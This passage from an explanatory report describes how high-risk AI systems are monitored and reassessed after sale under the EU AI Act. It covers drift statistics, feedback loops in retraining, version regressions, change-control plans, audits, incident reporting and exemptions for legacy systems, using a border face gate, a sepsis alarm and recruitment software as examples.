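For the gate this is 0.110 + 0.003 + 0.014, or about 0.13. Banks have long used the index on credit models. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 calls for a thorough check, so someone should look into a value of 0.13. The index is easy to calculate every week because it needs only the images, not the right answers. But it cannot distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one. If very bright images had replaced normal ones, the index would also have risen, but the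 error rate would have stayed the same.

The police can also count the rejected travellers whom an officer then finds to be genuine. With 10,000 honest travellers a week, they should expect about 155. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 192 (three standard deviations higher), so a count of 265 would be a clear warning. Actual counts vary more than this because of the weather, so the police should base the limit on past records.

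Officers' corrections show when the gate has wrongly stopped a traveller, but not when it has let an impostor through. The police therefore also need to test it from time to time by sending through volunteers with other people's passports.

Drift can be sudden. When the pandemic began, the share of patients for whom Epic's first sepsis model raised an alert rose from 9% to 21% at 24 American hospitals, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021. The University of Michigan switched the alarm off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Slower drift is easier to miss. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, analysed by Nong and colleagues in 2025, 61% of those with predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals counted even if they had checked only once, so the share that retest regularly is probably lower.

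### When a system changes its own data

Retraining a model on data that its own decisions have affected creates a feedback loop that can make the model worse. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain pattern of symptoms, and 40% of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The sepsis alarm flags them all. Doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases, so the hospital records 200 cases of sepsis instead of 400.

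The hospital then retrains the model on these records. The new model gives such patients a 20% risk because the old model's alerts led to early treatment that prevented sepsis. That risk score is below the 30% alert threshold, so the new model stops flagging them. Without early treatment, 400 of them develop sepsis the following year.

A reviewer can detect this by comparing observed with predicted cases:

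ratio = observed cases / predicted cases

On the latest records, the new model predicts 200 cases and the hospital observed 200, so the ratio is 1 and the model looks perfectly calibrated. On records from before the hospital installed the alarm, the ratio is 400/200 = 2. A hospital that plans to retrain its model should therefore keep some of those older records. They become less useful as patients and treatments change, because those changes can also move the ratio away from 1. Recording which patients received early treatment because of an alert also helps, because the reviewer can then analyse them separately.

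A random sample is better where mistakes do less harm, which rules out a hospital withholding treatment at random but allows an employer to interview applicants its software would reject. Without such interviews, the employer usually doesn't learn how those applicants would have done. If it interviews 100 low-scoring applicants chosen at random and finds 25 suitable where the software predicted 10, the ratio of actual to predicted suitable applicants is 2.5.

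### A better version can still break something

Suppose version 4.2 of the face matcher gets 300 of 10,000 stored test cases wrong, and version 4.3 gets 200 wrong. The new version may have corrected 180 old errors and introduced 80 new ones. If 60 of the new errors involve wheelchair users, the update has made the gate worse for them. The reviewer should therefore run both versions on the same cases and look at every case that went from right to wrong.

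An update to one system can also harm another that nobody changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes an imaginary hospital where one company's software estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another company's ward alarm uses the estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The first company's recalibration makes its software more accurate for elderly patients, but the second company validated its alarm with the old estimates.

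Suppose the alarm uses its more sensitive setting for patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%. If the update lowers an 80-year-old's estimate from 12% to 9%, the alarm switches to the less sensitive setting and may miss the first signs that she is getting worse. This can happen even if neither company has made a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to test the two systems together because it has both of them and the patients' records, and it should do so before installing an update to either.

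### Which changes require a new assessment

A change counts as a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then repeat the conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current deployer. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples of what may affect compliance.

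CERRE discusses a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. CERRE considers only the first case below fairly clear. The other answers are a cautious reading of the definition:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, with new staff data and video analysis | Likely, if the initial assessment did not cover this |
| The retailer uses it for all its jobs | Probably, because the assessed purpose was entry-level jobs |
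| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Depends on whether the provider planned and assessed this |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off in the settings menu | Probably not, if the provider assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Probably, unless the provider planned for it |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider.

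In a new assessment, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites. This rule is reasonable for a lift with a new door but harder to apply to a retrained model, because retraining can alter any of its answers. A provider that wants to skip the low-light tests should first show on a smaller sample that the results in low light have not changed.

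For most Annex III systems, the provider decides whether its own change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself, so an outsider may never examine either step. *Article 96* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE says were still in preparation in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the lists that already exist for medical software.

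### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so it is doubtful whether the exemption covers a model that engineers retrain by hand once a year. That may matter little, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

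A provider therefore has a reason to write a broad plan. But a plan that says only "we will improve the model regularly" should not be enough, since nobody can assess a change that the plan does not describe. A reviewer should check that the plan states the permitted changes, the data and tests for each, the results that would stop a release, and a way to return to the old version.

The plan should also require comparing each update with the version the assessor approved. Suppose a plan for a skin-lesion classifier allows each update to lower the share of melanomas detected by up to one percentage point from the previous version. After four years of quarterly updates, that share could drop from 95% to 79%, even though every update followed the plan.

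The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

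The two procedures differ mainly in who examines the plan. The FDA reviews every plan before it takes effect. In the EU, a notified body reviews the plan only if the system requires assessment by a notified body, so the provider of a recruitment tool approves its own plan. Under both procedures, a planned update can reach users without outside testing. A hospital that buys a classifier with such a plan should ask for each update's test results and run the new version on a sample of its own images.

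### Certificates and periodic audits

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates from notified bodies to four years for systems under Annex III and five for those under Annex I. To extend a certificate, the notified body has to reassess the system. It must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate earlier if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix this in time. This also covers drift, where a system stops meeting the requirements without any change to its software. Self-assessed systems have no certificate, so no expiry date requires anyone to reassess them.

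Point 4.7 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to tell the notified body, between assessments, about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It must also examine proposed changes to the quality management system, such as dropping the rule that an engineer repeats the low-light tests before each release.

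The procedure relies on the provider to recognise which changes matter. If the provider believes that a new version affects nothing important, the notified body may not hear of it until the next audit. Annex VII requires "periodic" audits but sets no interval and does not mention unannounced visits. The notified body may run additional tests during an audit but does not have to. An audit that only checks whether the provider follows its procedures would have the same weakness as TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP, so the auditor should also test software from a system in use.

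For products, the rules on audits apply but point 4.7 does not, so product law determines which changes the notified body must approve. Read literally, the power to run additional tests may not extend to products, because it covers systems with a certificate issued under Annex VII, which products do not receive. This gap matters less for medical devices, because current device law requires audits at least once a year and an unannounced one at least every five years, with tests on a sample of devices.

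### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, so that they can correct problems. Deployers can supply this data, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. The gate's manufacturer may therefore learn how many travellers the gate rejects, but not how many matches in the police database were false. The police have to monitor false matches themselves or let a reviewer do it.

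The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so a reviewer can examine it before approval. It should name the statistics to track (such as the stability index or the number of rejections that officers overturn), the values that require action, and the person who may switch the system off. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template. Under recital 41 in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

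A voluntary reviewer can link the verdict to the plan by stating when the verdict expires. For the gate, it could expire after two years, after any new version of the matcher, or as soon as the stability index exceeds 0.25.

### Serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or deployer learns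 of the incident:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The gate's manufacturer could not, for example, replace a faulty version with a new one and report the incident afterwards. For medical devices, this article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers injuries and deaths.

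These reports will catch sudden failures better than slow ones. A rise in the share of travellers wrongly rejected, from 1.55% to 2.65%, is probably not a serious incident unless it affects one ethnic group so strongly that it amounts to unlawful discrimination. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound, staff may not connect a patient's death with the missing alert. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

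### Tests by authorities after sale

Market surveillance authorities can examine a high-risk system at any time after sale, even if only the provider has assessed it. They may demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They may also see the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The EU's general law on market surveillance lets them inspect premises without notice, buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. An authority could, for example, buy a recruitment tool while posing as an employer and test it with prepared CVs. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality agency, can ask the authority to organise technical tests if the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred.

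The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises, and the new Article 75a adds to them. The Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it, and preserve data. It may appoint independent external experts and auditors, so a university laboratory could test a recruitment assistant that a model developer sells under its own name. The Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation. A company that resists risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

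For self-assessed systems, this is the only outside review that the provider cannot avoid, but authorities do not have to carry it out regularly. National authorities that suspect a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, a long time if the suspected fault is in software that thousands of employers use every day.

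### Systems that were on the market first

Many high-risk systems will be exempt from these rules for years because they were on sale before the rules applied. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to them only if their design later changes significantly. The cut-off date should be 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Only the Act's ban on certain practices applies to them even without such a change.

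The exception covers a type and model, not just the units already sold. According to recital 39, a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical units without additional certification. A company that installs one face-search system in a private stadium in November 2027 could therefore sell the same system to other stadiums in 2035 without a notified body ever having to examine it.

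The following systems may never undergo the reviews that the Act requires of newer ones:

- Biometric systems for private customers, such as stadium face search, would avoid the notified body.
- Recruitment and credit software would avoid even the provider's own assessment under the Act, as well as the duties to monitor performance and report incidents.
- Medical devices would still need a notified body where device law requires one, but it would not have to apply Article 15.

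Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. If the border gate goes on sale before December 2027, the police could use it under the old rules for up to two years and eight months. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is less clear whether the deadline covers a public hospital.

It may be hard to tell when a design has changed significantly. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is defined by comparison with the initial conformity assessment, which these systems never had. Recital 39 exempts new units as long as the design "remains unchanged" but applies the rules only after a "significant" change, so a provider that makes a small change cannot be sure whether the rules apply.

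This uncertainty gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even when they have weaknesses. A manufacturer that learns that a mask can fool its gate might hesitate to retrain the matcher if doing so could bring the whole system under the Act. Guidelines could reduce the problem by confirming that a repair that only makes a system more robust does not count as a significant change.

Until then, a buyer should ask when the first unit of the type went on sale in the EU and what the provider has changed since. If the system falls under the exception, the buyer can still use the contract to require an outside review, regular retests and prompt repairs.
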